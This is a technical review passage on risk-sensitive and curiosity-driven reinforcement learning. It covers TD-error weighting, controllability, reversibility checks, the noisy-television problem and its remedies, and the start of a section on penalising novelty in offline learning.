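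On the wet floor from the first section, where the fresh estimate for B is 5 or 9 with equal chance, the value settles at 7 with ordinary learning and at 6 with κ = 0.5. At 6, the errors are +3 and −1, and the weights turn them into +1.5 and −1.5, which average to zero. As κ approaches 1, the value approaches 5, the worst outcome. The agent therefore values an unpredictable square below its average outcome.

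The TD error settles at 0 where the outcome never varies, so the weights have no effect. The known cliff from the previous section keeps its value of −100, and the unseen trap keeps its misleading value of 5.

Mihatsch and Neuneier wanted to avoid the drawbacks of two older approaches. Planning for the worst case gives full weight to severe events that may never happen, and applying an exponential function to the total reward gives an agent no obvious way to learn without a model of its environment. Their learning rule needs no such model, and they prove that versions of several standard algorithms still converge with it.

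Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the two weights in Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule with an increasing function u. The agent adds αu(δ) to its estimate instead of αδ, and learning settles where the average of u(δ) is zero, or another reference level in the full version. The agent is cautious if the slope of u falls as δ rises, and bold if the slope increases. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule is the special case in which u consists of two straight lines that meet at zero.

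Shen and colleagues tested whether people learn this way by having 30 volunteers play 80 rounds of an investment game. In each round, volunteers decided three times how much to invest in a fictional stock, from 0 to 3 euros, and the size of each investment also determined which market came next. Investing 2 or 3 euros every time led to a path that earned 90 per round on average, while investing 0 or 1 led to a path that lost 9.75. The profitable path was also more variable, with a standard deviation of 14.9, compared with 6.9 for the losing path. Seventeen people mostly took the profitable path, six took the losing one, and seven showed no clear preference.

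Ordinary Q-learning could not explain the behavior of the last two groups. Shen and colleagues compared models by a score that penalizes poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. Applying a curved u to the TD error lowered the score by 500 points compared with ordinary Q-learning, while applying it to the reward alone lowered it by 23. For most people, the best-fitting curve flattened for both good and bad surprises, so doubling a surprise less than doubled its effect. A rule with one fixed weight for each sign cannot reproduce that. In brain scans taken during the game, the transformed TD errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. The transformed values correlated with activity in the striatum, the cingulate cortex and the insula, while ordinary Q-values predicted no changes in activity, even at a lenient statistical threshold.

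These results support the rule as a description of human learning, but not as a way to detect danger, because the least variable path in this game was the one that lost money.

### Caution at the moment of choice

Both rules build caution into the learned values, so the agent loses the true averages. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis supervised by Precup, gives this as a reason to leave the values unchanged. Another reason is that pessimistic values can produce absurd behavior. Law describes an experiment by Gaskett in which an agent that learned worst-case values jumped off a cliff from its starting square. Under those values, a fall was inevitable, and each step before it would have added to the total penalty.

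Law's agent learns ordinary values and applies caution only when it picks an action. The risk of an action is

Risk(s, a) = λH(s, a) − (1 − λ)E[r] / max|E[r]|

H is the entropy of the outcomes, which is 0 if only one next state is possible and grows as the chances spread over more states. E[r] is the expected immediate reward, divided by the largest absolute value among the available actions. The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments, which used a version of this measure that looks two steps ahead. The agent then computes a risk-adjusted utility,

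U(s, a) = p(1 − Risk(s, a)) + (1 − p)Q(s, a)

and picks actions with a higher U more often. At p = 0 it considers only long-term value, and at p = 1 only risk.

Unlike a TD error, the entropy in this formula comes from a model of where each action can lead, so it measures only chance and is not affected by a poorly learned value. In a preliminary test where only some squares were slippery, an agent that used only the entropy term stayed far from them. An agent that used only the reward term passed much closer, and one with no risk measure walked straight through them.

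The main tests used 20-by-20 grids. One move in five slipped into a square next to the intended one. The agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off a cliff, and 0 for everything else. The cliff was close to the agent's route in one grid and far from it in the other. Law averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each.

When the agent had the true model from the start, moderate caution worked best, and its advantage appeared in the earliest episodes. Total caution (p = 1) failed because the agent gave no weight to long-term value and so had little incentive to head for the goal. In the grid with the nearby cliff, it wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode, and about 70 percent of its episodes still ended with a fall. That is only roughly one fall per 57,000 steps, but limiting the risk of single actions does not limit the risk of a whole task if it also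 makes the task last longer.

Agents that had to learn the model took about twice as many episodes to reach the same score in training, and their final policies scored much lower. Caution still helped when the cliff was far away, but near the cliff a cautious agent could end up with a worse policy than one that ignored risk. The learned model was least accurate at the two extremes of p. Law suggests this is because the boldest agents died too soon to collect much data, while the most cautious ones kept returning to the same states.

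It is also unclear how much the entropy term contributed to the main results. Every move had the same chance of slipping, so entropy varied little across these grids, and the expected-reward term probably contributed most to marking the cliff.

### Controllability

Law's method needs a model, which becomes expensive when states have many features. Gehring and Precup kept the idea of adding caution only when the agent acts, but took the signal from the TD error that the agent computes anyway. After each step the agent updates its estimate of controllability, defined earlier as minus the average |δ|:

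C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(|δ| + C(s, a))

The learning rate α′ is smaller than the learning rate for the values, and in the grid experiment it is a tenth as large. The method uses the absolute error rather than the squared error because a few extreme errors distort it less. C affects only the choice of action, through the sum Q + ωC, so the values in Q remain estimates of actual reward.

Their first test used an 18 by 18 grid with several "slippery" patches. Despite the name, every move went where the agent intended. An ordinary move gave a reward of −1, and a move out of a slippery square gave a random reward between −12 and 10. Over 10,000 runs of 2,400 episodes, agents that used controllability learned faster and had less variable returns than agents without it. The patches showed up correctly on a map of the learned C. Values were most stable at the end of training when ω was intermediate.

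The average of −12 and 10 is −1, so a slippery square gave the same average reward as any other. The agent learned to avoid variance in reward rather than low average reward, and even a one-step detour would have reduced its expected reward.

The set-up also limited how well C could steer the agent. The random reward came on leaving a slippery square in any direction, so all four actions there had the same controllability, about −5.5 once the learned values were accurate, and C could not favor one over another. A move into a slippery patch always gave a reward of −1. It had lower controllability than other moves mainly because the random rewards kept disturbing the learned values of the squares inside the patch.

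A version of the update that looks ahead avoids this problem by adding the discounted controllability of the next state and action to the target, so that low controllability spreads back along the path. Gehring and Precup introduced it for their second test, where the agent could not tell all states apart. Two routes of equal length led to the goal, but one contained a state with an observation found nowhere else. Every move was deterministic and gave a reward of −1, so the TD errors came from confusing one state with another rather than from chance in the environment. Agents with a moderate ω settled on the more recognizable route sooner, while a very large ω slowed learning because the agents explored too little.

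The third test was a simulated helicopter that had to hover near a point in random winds. Its state had 12 dimensions, and the agent chose among 256 combinations of controls. A crash ended the episode, and earlier crashes brought larger penalties. Over 50 runs, both versions with a positive ω kept the helicopter in the air significantly longer than the version with ω = 0, which did not use controllability. Gehring and Precup tuned the learning rate for the ω = 0 version and reused it for the others, which if anything favored the ω = 0 version.

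The strongest setting, ω = 50, drastically improved performance during learning but produced a worse final policy. The agent had become too cautious to find better ways of flying. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω over time but did not test this.

They attribute the early gains to the nature of the task. One bad action can crash a helicopter, while keeping it in the air takes many good ones. An agent that survives longer also collects more data. And because many sequences of actions lead to the same state, an agent that declines a risky action can usually try it later.

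Controllability (C) reflects both chance and the agent's ignorance, as the variance split in the previous section implies. Gehring and Precup regard this as useful. At first, C is low wherever the values are poorly learned, so the agent prefers places it knows. As the values improve, C rises until only chance lowers it. However, C rises only for actions the agent keeps taking. In the helicopter test, 5 percent of choices were random, which provided some data on avoided actions but could also cause crashes.

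*Safe Option-Critic* (2018) extends the idea to options, which are learned skills that last for several steps. It defines controllability as the negative of the variance of the TD error. Variance gives rare large errors more weight than the average absolute error does. The method adds controllability to the objective that the agent maximizes, so caution affects the skills the agent learns as well as its choice between actions.

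### Stopping before a step that cannot be undone

Unlike the methods so far, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) considers whether the agent can get back from where it is going. It simultaneously trains a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to try to return to the starting position. Before the forward policy takes an action, the agent checks the reset policy's value for that action, Q_reset(s, a). If the value is below a threshold, Q_min, the agent cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.

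When a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, the separately trained value function Q_reset estimates the probability that the agent can still get back, which is a measure of reversibility. The trigger is therefore a low value rather than a TD error, and the agent can check it before acting.

Learned values can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of reset critics and compared three rules for combining their values. The pessimistic rule aborts if any critic's value is below Q_min, the realist rule aborts if the mean value is below Q_min, and the optimistic rule aborts only if every critic's value is below Q_min.

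The experiments measured the number of hard resets, in which a person would have to put the robot back by hand. In a small grid with squares the agent could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many hard resets. With a running robot on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and reached a much higher reward, because the agent spent less time stuck at the bottom.

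In the grid, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and the other two failed to solve the task when Q_min was high. In the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference to the number of resets or the final performance. If aborting on the lowest of 20 estimates works about as well as aborting on the highest, disagreement among the estimates can't have changed many abort decisions.

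On the puck task, however, an agent with a single critic failed to learn and still needed many hard resets. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the ensemble helped mostly by making predictions in new states less biased, and that how cautiously the predictions were combined mattered less. They ran each setting five times, and the reported medians exclude runs that didn't solve the task, although in most experiments every run did.

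Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has to visit a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid that state. The agent also treats every hard reset as equally bad, whether a robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass.

### The same error as an attraction

Other researchers have built agents that maximize the quantity that Gehring and Precup's agent minimizes. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called QXplore, which trains one Q-function on the task's rewards and a second one whose reward is the |δ| of the first. Each Q-function has its own policy, and the two share their data. The first Q-function therefore learns from the data that the second policy collects in states where the first Q-function's predictions are poor.

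In one test of QXplore, a simulated running robot earns 0 per step while it stays within one unit of its starting point, −1 per step outside that range, and 100 per step once it has moved five units forward. An agent that retreats from the penalties never finds the large reward. In QXplore, the unexpected penalties raised |δ|, which drew the exploring policy outward, and it quickly found the reward. Random network distillation, which seeks novelty, did much worse. On three tasks with a robot arm and a changing target, QXplore outperformed random network distillation, which did better than chance only on the easiest. The two methods were about equal on a task that hid the reward far away.

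Before any rewards have appeared, correct values would be the same everywhere and |δ| would be 0, but neural networks do not extrapolate that well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained networks to output 0 on a limited range of inputs and found that their outputs drifted away from 0 outside that range. Without rewards, |δ| therefore becomes a rough measure of novelty, so an agent that avoids high |δ| would also avoid new places.

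A version that sought only outcomes better than predicted solved the hidden-reward task but did much worse than the version that used |δ|, probably because the useful drift goes in both directions.

Late in training, the exploring policy would make the running robot race up to the line where the reward began and stop short, or cross the line and run back. Errors were largest at this boundary, so the policy stayed there. This gave the other policy useful data about the reward, but the same behavior at the edge of a real drop would be dangerous. Simmons-Edler and colleagues contrast their "risky" exploration with the "safe" kind of Gehring and Precup. They advise against risky exploration where failures have real consequences, unless there are additional constraints or the agent uses the sign of the error to avoid bad outcomes.

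Griesbach and D'Eramo found that policies that seek errors are hard to train, and they address three causes:

- The exploring policy may collect data too unlike what the task policy would encounter. Their agent therefore gets one proposed action from each policy and usually takes the one with the larger advantage by its own measure.
- Adding up |δ| over an episode gives the explorer a reason never to finish, since every extra step earns a little more. They have it seek the largest single error ahead instead.
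- The errors change as the task policy learns. The explorer's value function therefore receives the task value function's outputs for 16 probe inputs, which show how that function has changed.

The second change gives a new forecast of errors, which they learn with the update

D(s, a) ← max(|δ|, γD(s′, a′))

where a′ is the explorer's next action. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues' forecast, described in the previous section, adds up squared errors along the way, so a hundred small errors can outweigh one large one. D registers only the largest, after discounting. A cautious agent could use the same forecast with a minus sign, but Griesbach and D'Eramo use it only to attract the explorer.

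The experiments covered eight simulated tasks, each with three kinds of reward, and every combination was run 20 times. Where rewards guided the agent at every step, the method performed about as well as the standard algorithms it extends. Where rewards came only at the goal, it did somewhat better. The largest gains came where every action was also penalized, so that doing nothing scored better than most attempts. On a pendulum task with such penalties, no run of a standard algorithm reached the goal. In a one-legged hopping task, the method brought no improvement even with difficult rewards.

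The tasks with action costs are a hard case for controllability too. An agent that stands still can predict its reward perfectly, so its C is close to 0, and a positive ω would further discourage it from moving.

### What decides the sign

The helicopter and the running robot differ most in the consequences of a mistake. A crash ended the helicopter's flight and its supply of data, while the running robot's penalties were small and temporary, and a large reward lay beyond them. Whether to reward or penalize |δ| depends on how the harm from an error compares with the value of what the agent learns from it. The size of |δ| contains no information about either, so a designer has to make this comparison.

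Whether to reward or penalize prediction error also depends on its source. Further visits to a state would reduce error caused by ignorance but not error caused by chance. Since |δ| mixes the two, either a bonus or a penalty based on it will be wrong for part of the error.

Whether an agent should avoid unpredictable states can also depend on its reserves. Law cites an experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, small birds that could choose between a feeder that always gave three seeds and one that gave none or six with equal chance. At 19°C, three seeds were enough to maintain their energy, and they preferred the steady feeder. At 1°C, three seeds were too few, and they preferred the gamble. Both feeders averaged three seeds, and the variance of each was the same at both temperatures. Law argues similarly that an artificial agent will starve if it always avoids a cliff that separates it from its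 only source of food.

Researchers disagree about when an agent should be cautious. According to Law, Mihatsch and Neuneier recommend a small κ until learning has converged and a larger one in later runs, so that the agent gathers information first and becomes careful afterwards. Law also reviews a method by Geibel that first finds a policy that is as safe as possible, then gives reward more weight until the number of safe states begins to fall. Gehring and Precup also put caution first, suggesting that ω be lowered over time. Learning boldly at first makes sense in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but a physical machine that can break has to be careful from the start, even though it then knows least about what to avoid.

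No experiment here directly compares avoiding unpredictable states with seeking them. Gehring and Precup note that a negative weight in their method could encourage visits to less controllable states, but they tested only weights of zero or more. Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested several ways of seeking unpredictable states but none of avoiding them. A fair test would run both approaches on the same task with the same amount of experience, and measure failures during learning as well as final reward.

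### Keeping risk and ignorance apart

An agent that estimates chance and ignorance separately can reward one and penalize the other. *Weight a moment* (Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov, 2026) describes an agent that learns the average of its total future reward and the average of that total squared, which together give the variance. The variance represents chance. The agent also holds a probability distribution over these quantities, which narrows as data comes in, and the width of this distribution represents ignorance.

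The agent scores each action by its mean return minus c standard deviations, so variable returns lower the action's score. It then adds a bonus called the value of information, which is how much its choice would improve on average if it knew the action's true score.

An unfamiliar action gets a bonus only if learning its true score could change the agent's decision. Suppose a familiar action has a score of 5, and an unfamiliar one has a score of either 0 or 8 with equal probability. The unfamiliar action's expected score is only 4. But if the agent knew the true score, it would switch half the time and gain 3, so the bonus is 1.5. This raises the total to 5.5, and the agent tries the unfamiliar action. If the two possible scores were 3 and 5, the expected score would still be 4, but neither score would beat the familiar action's. The bonus would be 0, and the agent would choose the familiar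 action.

Zaghw and colleagues tested this on a version of a psychological task in which a player inflates a balloon. Each successful pump adds one point, and the player can stop at any time and keep the points, but gets nothing if the balloon bursts. After k successful pumps, the next one bursts the balloon with probability 1/(10 − k), so a plan to stop after k pumps succeeds with probability (10 − k)/10. With c = 0, the best plan is to stop after 5 pumps, which earns 2.5 points on average and bursts the balloon half the time. With c = 1, the best plan is to stop after 2 pumps, which lowers the chance of a burst to 20 percent. With c = 2, it is to stop after 1 pump, which lowers the chance to 10 percent.

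Zaghw and colleagues compared their agent over 2,000 episodes with one that learned the same statistics but did not represent its uncertainty about them. With c above 0, their agent approached the best stopping point much earlier and burst far fewer balloons on the way. The other agent took too much risk early on, when it had little experience, and too little later. They suggest that its early explosions made it too cautious.

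The two agents differed in how they explored as well as in whether they measured their own ignorance. The agent without that measure sometimes took random actions, and some of its bursts may have come from these actions rather than from misjudged risk. The task is also very small, and a burst loses only the points from one round, so the agent could learn about bursts by causing them. With an irreversible hazard, it would have to consider disaster possible before ever seeing one. If its initial beliefs gave the unseen trap no chance of a value near −100, the value of information could even lead it into the trap.

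## Experiments with irrelevant noise and the noisy television

A television showing static constantly produces new pictures that an agent cannot learn to predict. An agent that is rewarded for its prediction errors can therefore keep collecting reward forever by watching the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. They have studied it mostly as a weakness of curious agents, but static would also mislead a cautious agent or a safety monitor that treats prediction errors as signs of danger.

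### From a warning in 1991 to an experiment in 2018

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, rewarded a controller whenever its forward model predicted wrongly. As the model improved, the reward would fade and the controller would move on to something else. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, which Schmidhuber published the same year, pointed out that if part of the environment is random, the controller will concentrate on that part, because the model keeps making errors there without improving. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its errors.

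*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes the trap as an agent sitting in front of a screen full of white noise. It also describes the opposite case, an agent that always stays in the dark, where everything is predictable and there is nothing to learn.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the noisy-television thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had trained agents in 54 simulated environments with forward-model error as the only reward. They did not see noise trap the agents in any of the games, so they built an environment to produce this effect.

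The environment was a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an additional action that switched it to a random channel.

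The forward model predicted a compressed code for the next image rather than the image itself. Burda and colleagues tested two kinds of code. Random features come from a network with fixed random weights. Inverse-dynamics features, which *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced, come from a network trained to infer which action the agent took from the images before and after it. Training gives this network no incentive to encode things that the agent cannot affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. But the agent can change the television's picture with the remote control, so the network has to encode that change to identify the button press.

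The television slowed learning with both kinds of features. Burda and colleagues call the slowdown drastic and show it in learning curves, but they do not give a number for it. Some of the agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, though this shows only that agents with a goal to find can overcome the distraction.

Even when an environment is not random, some prediction errors may never go away if the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too small or the view of the state is incomplete. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but predicting where each one will land is so hard that a curiosity-driven robot might never stop playing with them.

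### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid the problem by changing what the agent has to predict. Their method has four steps:

1. Create a target network with random weights and never train it. It turns any observation into a list of numbers.
2. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has collected.
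3. When the agent receives a new observation, feed it to both networks.
4. Use the squared gap between the two outputs as the exploration bonus.

A forward model has to predict the next image before it arrives, so it cannot reliably predict an image that depends on a coin toss. The predictor in this method receives the new image as input and has to match the output of the target network. That output is always the same for the same image, however random the events that led to the image.

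Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. They want to measure the first. A fixed target removes the randomness, and giving the predictor and target networks similar designs removes the third cause, since the predictor can then represent the target. Imperfect training remains a source of error.

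"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports tests on Atari games with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and few rewards, random network distillation reached an average score of 8,152. A version that differed only in using forward-model error as the exploration bonus scored 400, below the 2,497 of an agent with no bonus. The forward-model agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway, sticky actions made it impossible to predict which room the next step would end in, so the prediction error there never went away.

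The same experiments give some evidence about danger. During one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it passed an obstacle or picked up an object. The largest spike came when it first handled a torch. Once agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept playing with hazards, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. If so, novelty and danger coincided in this game because the agent had already learned to stay alive.

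Random network distillation can handle random transitions between familiar images, but not an endless supply of new ones, because each new image is an unfamiliar input that keeps the predictor's error high. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world with a "television", an action that replaces about half of the agent's observation with random integers. In two video games, the equivalent action replaces the screen with random photographs. In both settings, random network distillation explored well without the television and poorly with it.

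The signal can also become too weak. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the method depends on a suitable initial random network, and that the bonus disappears as the predictor learns to copy the target on every input. A monitor whose predictor kept training would lose sensitivity in the same way. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, but a new picture is still just as unfamiliar.

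### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy pays the agent for the drop in the model's error. In the form given by *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), the reward for a step is

reward = error before the update − error after the update

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions gets no reward from static on average, because static is as unpredictable after an update as before it. Schmidhuber tested this idea in a world with 100 states, some of which reacted at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration. The test did not include an agent rewarded for the errors themselves, so it did not measure how much of the gain came from avoiding noise.

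As *Curiosity-Critic* points out, the difference between two errors on a single step is very noisy in practice. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) addresses this with a method called learning progress monitoring, which trains a second network to predict how large the forward model's error was, on average, before its latest update. The reward is this prediction minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. If the squared error at a television is 4 before and after the update, the reward is log 4 − log 4 = 0. If the squared error in a new corridor falls from 4 to 1, the reward is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39.

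Hou and colleagues prove that the average is necessary. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, their reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. If the reward instead uses the error of a single earlier model, it can be negative even when the model has learned something.

One of their tests uses pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 is followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. A good exploration signal should eventually fall to zero for both kinds of pair. Theirs did so after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, described below, took about 400 steps and gave the random pairs a higher reward in the meantime.

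Hou and colleagues also used a 3D maze with 2,176 states in three versions: one without noise, one with a wall of flickering pixels, and one where the agent saw a random photograph in place of its normal view when it stood idle. Their agent visited an average of 1,348 states across the three versions, 95 more than the next best method. Its advantage came from the two noisy versions, where it visited 1,434 and 1,340 states. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better.

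### Disagreement among forward models

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* rewards an agent for the variance among the predictions of five forward models. Once a random transition is familiar, all five models still predict each picture wrongly, but their predictions agree, so the reward disappears.

In the digit test, disagreement fell to almost zero for both kinds of pair, while forward-model error stayed higher for the random pairs. In a copy of Burda and colleagues' maze, the two signals worked about equally well without the television, but disagreement worked better when the television was present. Disagreement also worked better in Atari games with sticky actions.

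A test on a real robot arm produced the most striking results, but it is weak evidence about noise. After 700 practice interactions, the agent that sought disagreement touched unfamiliar objects in 67 percent of its attempts, compared with 17 percent for random movements and 1 percent for an agent that sought forward-model error. The two trained agents also used different learning algorithms, which may account for much of the gap between them. Disagreement does not depend on what happens next, so the researchers could adjust the policy directly to increase it, whereas the other agent had to learn by trial and error.

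Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that disagreement is less robust than these results suggest. It withstood the television in their grid world, but in Super Mario Bros. it did considerably worse when the television showed random pixels than when it showed photographs. With the pixels, every method except their own failed badly. They suggest that ensembles break down when the source of noise produces many new states. Training can make the models' predictions converge on what follows a familiar picture, but the models have no shared data on what follows a new one.

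### Subtracting the estimated chance

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method estimates how much of an error is due to chance and subtracts it. A single network makes two predictions about each pixel of the next observation, its average value and its variance. The reward is

reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

where η sets how much to subtract. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.

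The network learns the variance by minimizing the squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus λ times the logarithm of the predicted variance. The division lets the network lower its loss by predicting a high variance where its errors remain large, and the logarithm penalizes high variance so that the network doesn't predict it everywhere.

In the grid world, an agent seeking plain forward-model error visited far fewer states when the television was present, but the television had almost no effect on an agent with the subtraction. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the subtraction again kept the agent exploring where the other methods failed. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a naturally occurring noisy television in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze. An agent using inverse-dynamics features repeatedly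 drove in and out of the maze, dropping dynamite. With the subtraction, the agent avoided this trap.

The method can be sensitive to its settings. In one series of grid-world runs with the television, the agent found 92 new states with λ = 0.1 but only 5 with λ = 1. This may be because the loss for a given squared error is lowest when the predicted variance equals that error divided by λ. With λ = 0.1, the network therefore tends to predict ten times the true variance, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues had to clip negative rewards to zero. The setting that worked best in the grid world thus removed far more than the error due to chance. A curious agent can tolerate that, but in an alarm the same setting could also remove errors due to ignorance.

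In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) make a similar separation, using causal models to divide each outcome into a predictable and an unpredictable part.

Hou and colleagues compared several of these signals on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a car drives in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The car's possible positions and speeds are divided into 100 bins, and the table gives the percentage of bins that each agent visited.

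| Signal the agent seeks | No noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated chance | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least, but its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress varied by ±14.6 points. Without noise, disagreement clearly explored more. Subtracting chance did poorly even without noise, unlike in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own experiments, which may again be due to its sensitivity to settings.

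### Seeking predictable variety

In *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, Still and Precup's agent maximizes predictive information instead of being rewarded for errors. Predictive information is how much the current state and action reveal about the next state. It equals the overall uncertainty about the next state minus the uncertainty that remains once the current state and action are known. Static scores zero because the present does not help predict the next picture, and a dark room also scores zero because there is no uncertainty to begin with.

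One of their worked examples is a world with two states. In the reliable state, the actions "stay" and "flip" always work as intended. In the unreliable state, both actions lead to either state with equal probability. If the agent spends a fraction q of its time in the unreliable state, its predictive information is H(q) − q bits, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. This is highest at q = 1/3, which the agent achieves by choosing "stay" three times out of four in the reliable state. An agent that sought prediction errors would always choose "flip" in the reliable state and spend two thirds of its time in the unreliable one.

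This is a calculation, not a test on camera images. The agent needs the probability of each next state, which is hard to estimate when the states are images.

### When the agent should avoid errors

An agent that avoids prediction errors would always choose "stay" in the reliable state. If the unreliable state were harmless, the agent would lose access to half of its world for no benefit. Gehring and Precup's agent similarly learned to avoid patches whose rewards were random but ordinary on average. Such an agent would naturally end up in a dark room, where there is little to predict wrongly.

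Avoiding prediction errors can even give an agent a reason to lose a game. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues did not tell their curious agents when a game had ended, so losing only returned them to the start. The agents learned to avoid losing because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. An agent that avoided prediction errors would be drawn to the start, and so to losing, for the same reason.

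A monitor can fail similarly by raising a stream of false alarms. Suppose engineers set an alarm threshold on forward-model error so that 1 percent of harmless images in a quiet building trigger it. If the robot stops in a lobby with a flickering screen and checks ten images per second, it could raise 600 alarms a minute, and more training would not reduce them. Raising the threshold above the error caused by the static would stop these alarms, but the monitor would then miss any hazard that causes a smaller error.

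An alarm based on the TD error is less sensitive to static. Static has no effect on δ if it changes neither the reward nor the learned values. But a neural network's value estimates may still vary somewhat with static. If static adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to the estimated values of successive images, then with γ = 0.9 it adds errors with a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.81), about 1.35, to δ. Random rewards affect δ directly, so a harmless lottery can set off this alarm, much as a noisy television can set off an alarm based on predicting images.

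The remedies for the noisy-television problem were designed to make an agent ignore randomness. This does not hurt a curious agent, which cannot learn anything from randomness, but it may be a serious problem for an agent that uses prediction errors to avoid danger. A robot's skids on a wet floor are also random, so a signal that filters out static will filter them out too once the robot has enough data.

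Learning progress is the least suitable of these signals for detecting danger. If an agent already predicts the effects of a cliff correctly, its error is zero before and after each update, so its progress there is zero, just as it is in front of a noisy television or in a safe corridor. An agent that treated progress as a sign of danger would avoid only the places where it was still learning. Progress also requires continued training, so a model frozen before deployment would make none anywhere.

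Subtracting chance from the prediction error needs care when the goal is caution rather than curiosity. In the video games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used η = 2, so a fully learned source of static with variance σ² gave an average reward of σ² − 2σ² = −σ², which drives a curious agent away from the static. If a designer reversed the sign to make the agent cautious, the static would give +σ² and attract it. Setting negative values to zero before reversing the sign prevents this, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates can also be unreliable on data unlike the training data. If the estimate is too high in an unfamiliar place, it cancels the error that should have signaled danger.

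Ensemble disagreement and random network distillation carry over best to detecting dangerous states. Both signals decrease when the noise consists of familiar images and can stay high in places the agent has never seen, as a novelty alarm requires. However, they would still raise false alarms at a screen that keeps showing new pictures, and they would miss a familiar danger such as a cliff.

Maximizing predictive information already steers the agent away from pure noise, so there is no need to change its sign. It also gives the agent a reason to avoid dead ends. In a pit with no way out, the next state is always the same, so predictive information there is zero. But the agent can take this into account only if its model already includes the pit.

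These predictions about alarms are inferred from how the signals work, because all the noise experiments above measured exploration. None added irrelevant noise to a safety monitor, or to a TD error used as a warning, and counted the false alarms. The closest tests are Gehring and Precup's experiment with random rewards and Zitovsky and colleagues' comparison of ways to choose a value function under adjustable randomness. A direct test could place a television in view of a monitored robot, keep the alarm threshold fixed, and measure both the extra alarms and the share of real hazards the monitor still catches.

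## Experiments that penalise novelty and surprise

A curious agent moves toward what it cannot predict and so collects the data that correct its predictions. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behavior, so it cannot collect such data. This setting suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error could hurt people. Some researchers have turned curiosity bonuses into penalties for offline agents, an approach known as anti-exploration.

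### Why a fixed record calls for caution

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction with two exits. The record contains a thousand trips through the left exit, which is worth 5, and none through the right exit, which leads down a stairwell and is worth −100. The value function has learned 5 for the left exit, but for the right exit it can only generalise from other places, and it happens to output 8. A robot that learned by trial and error would go right, fall, and lower its estimate. An offline robot, which learns only from the record, never gets that correction, so its finished policy is to go right.

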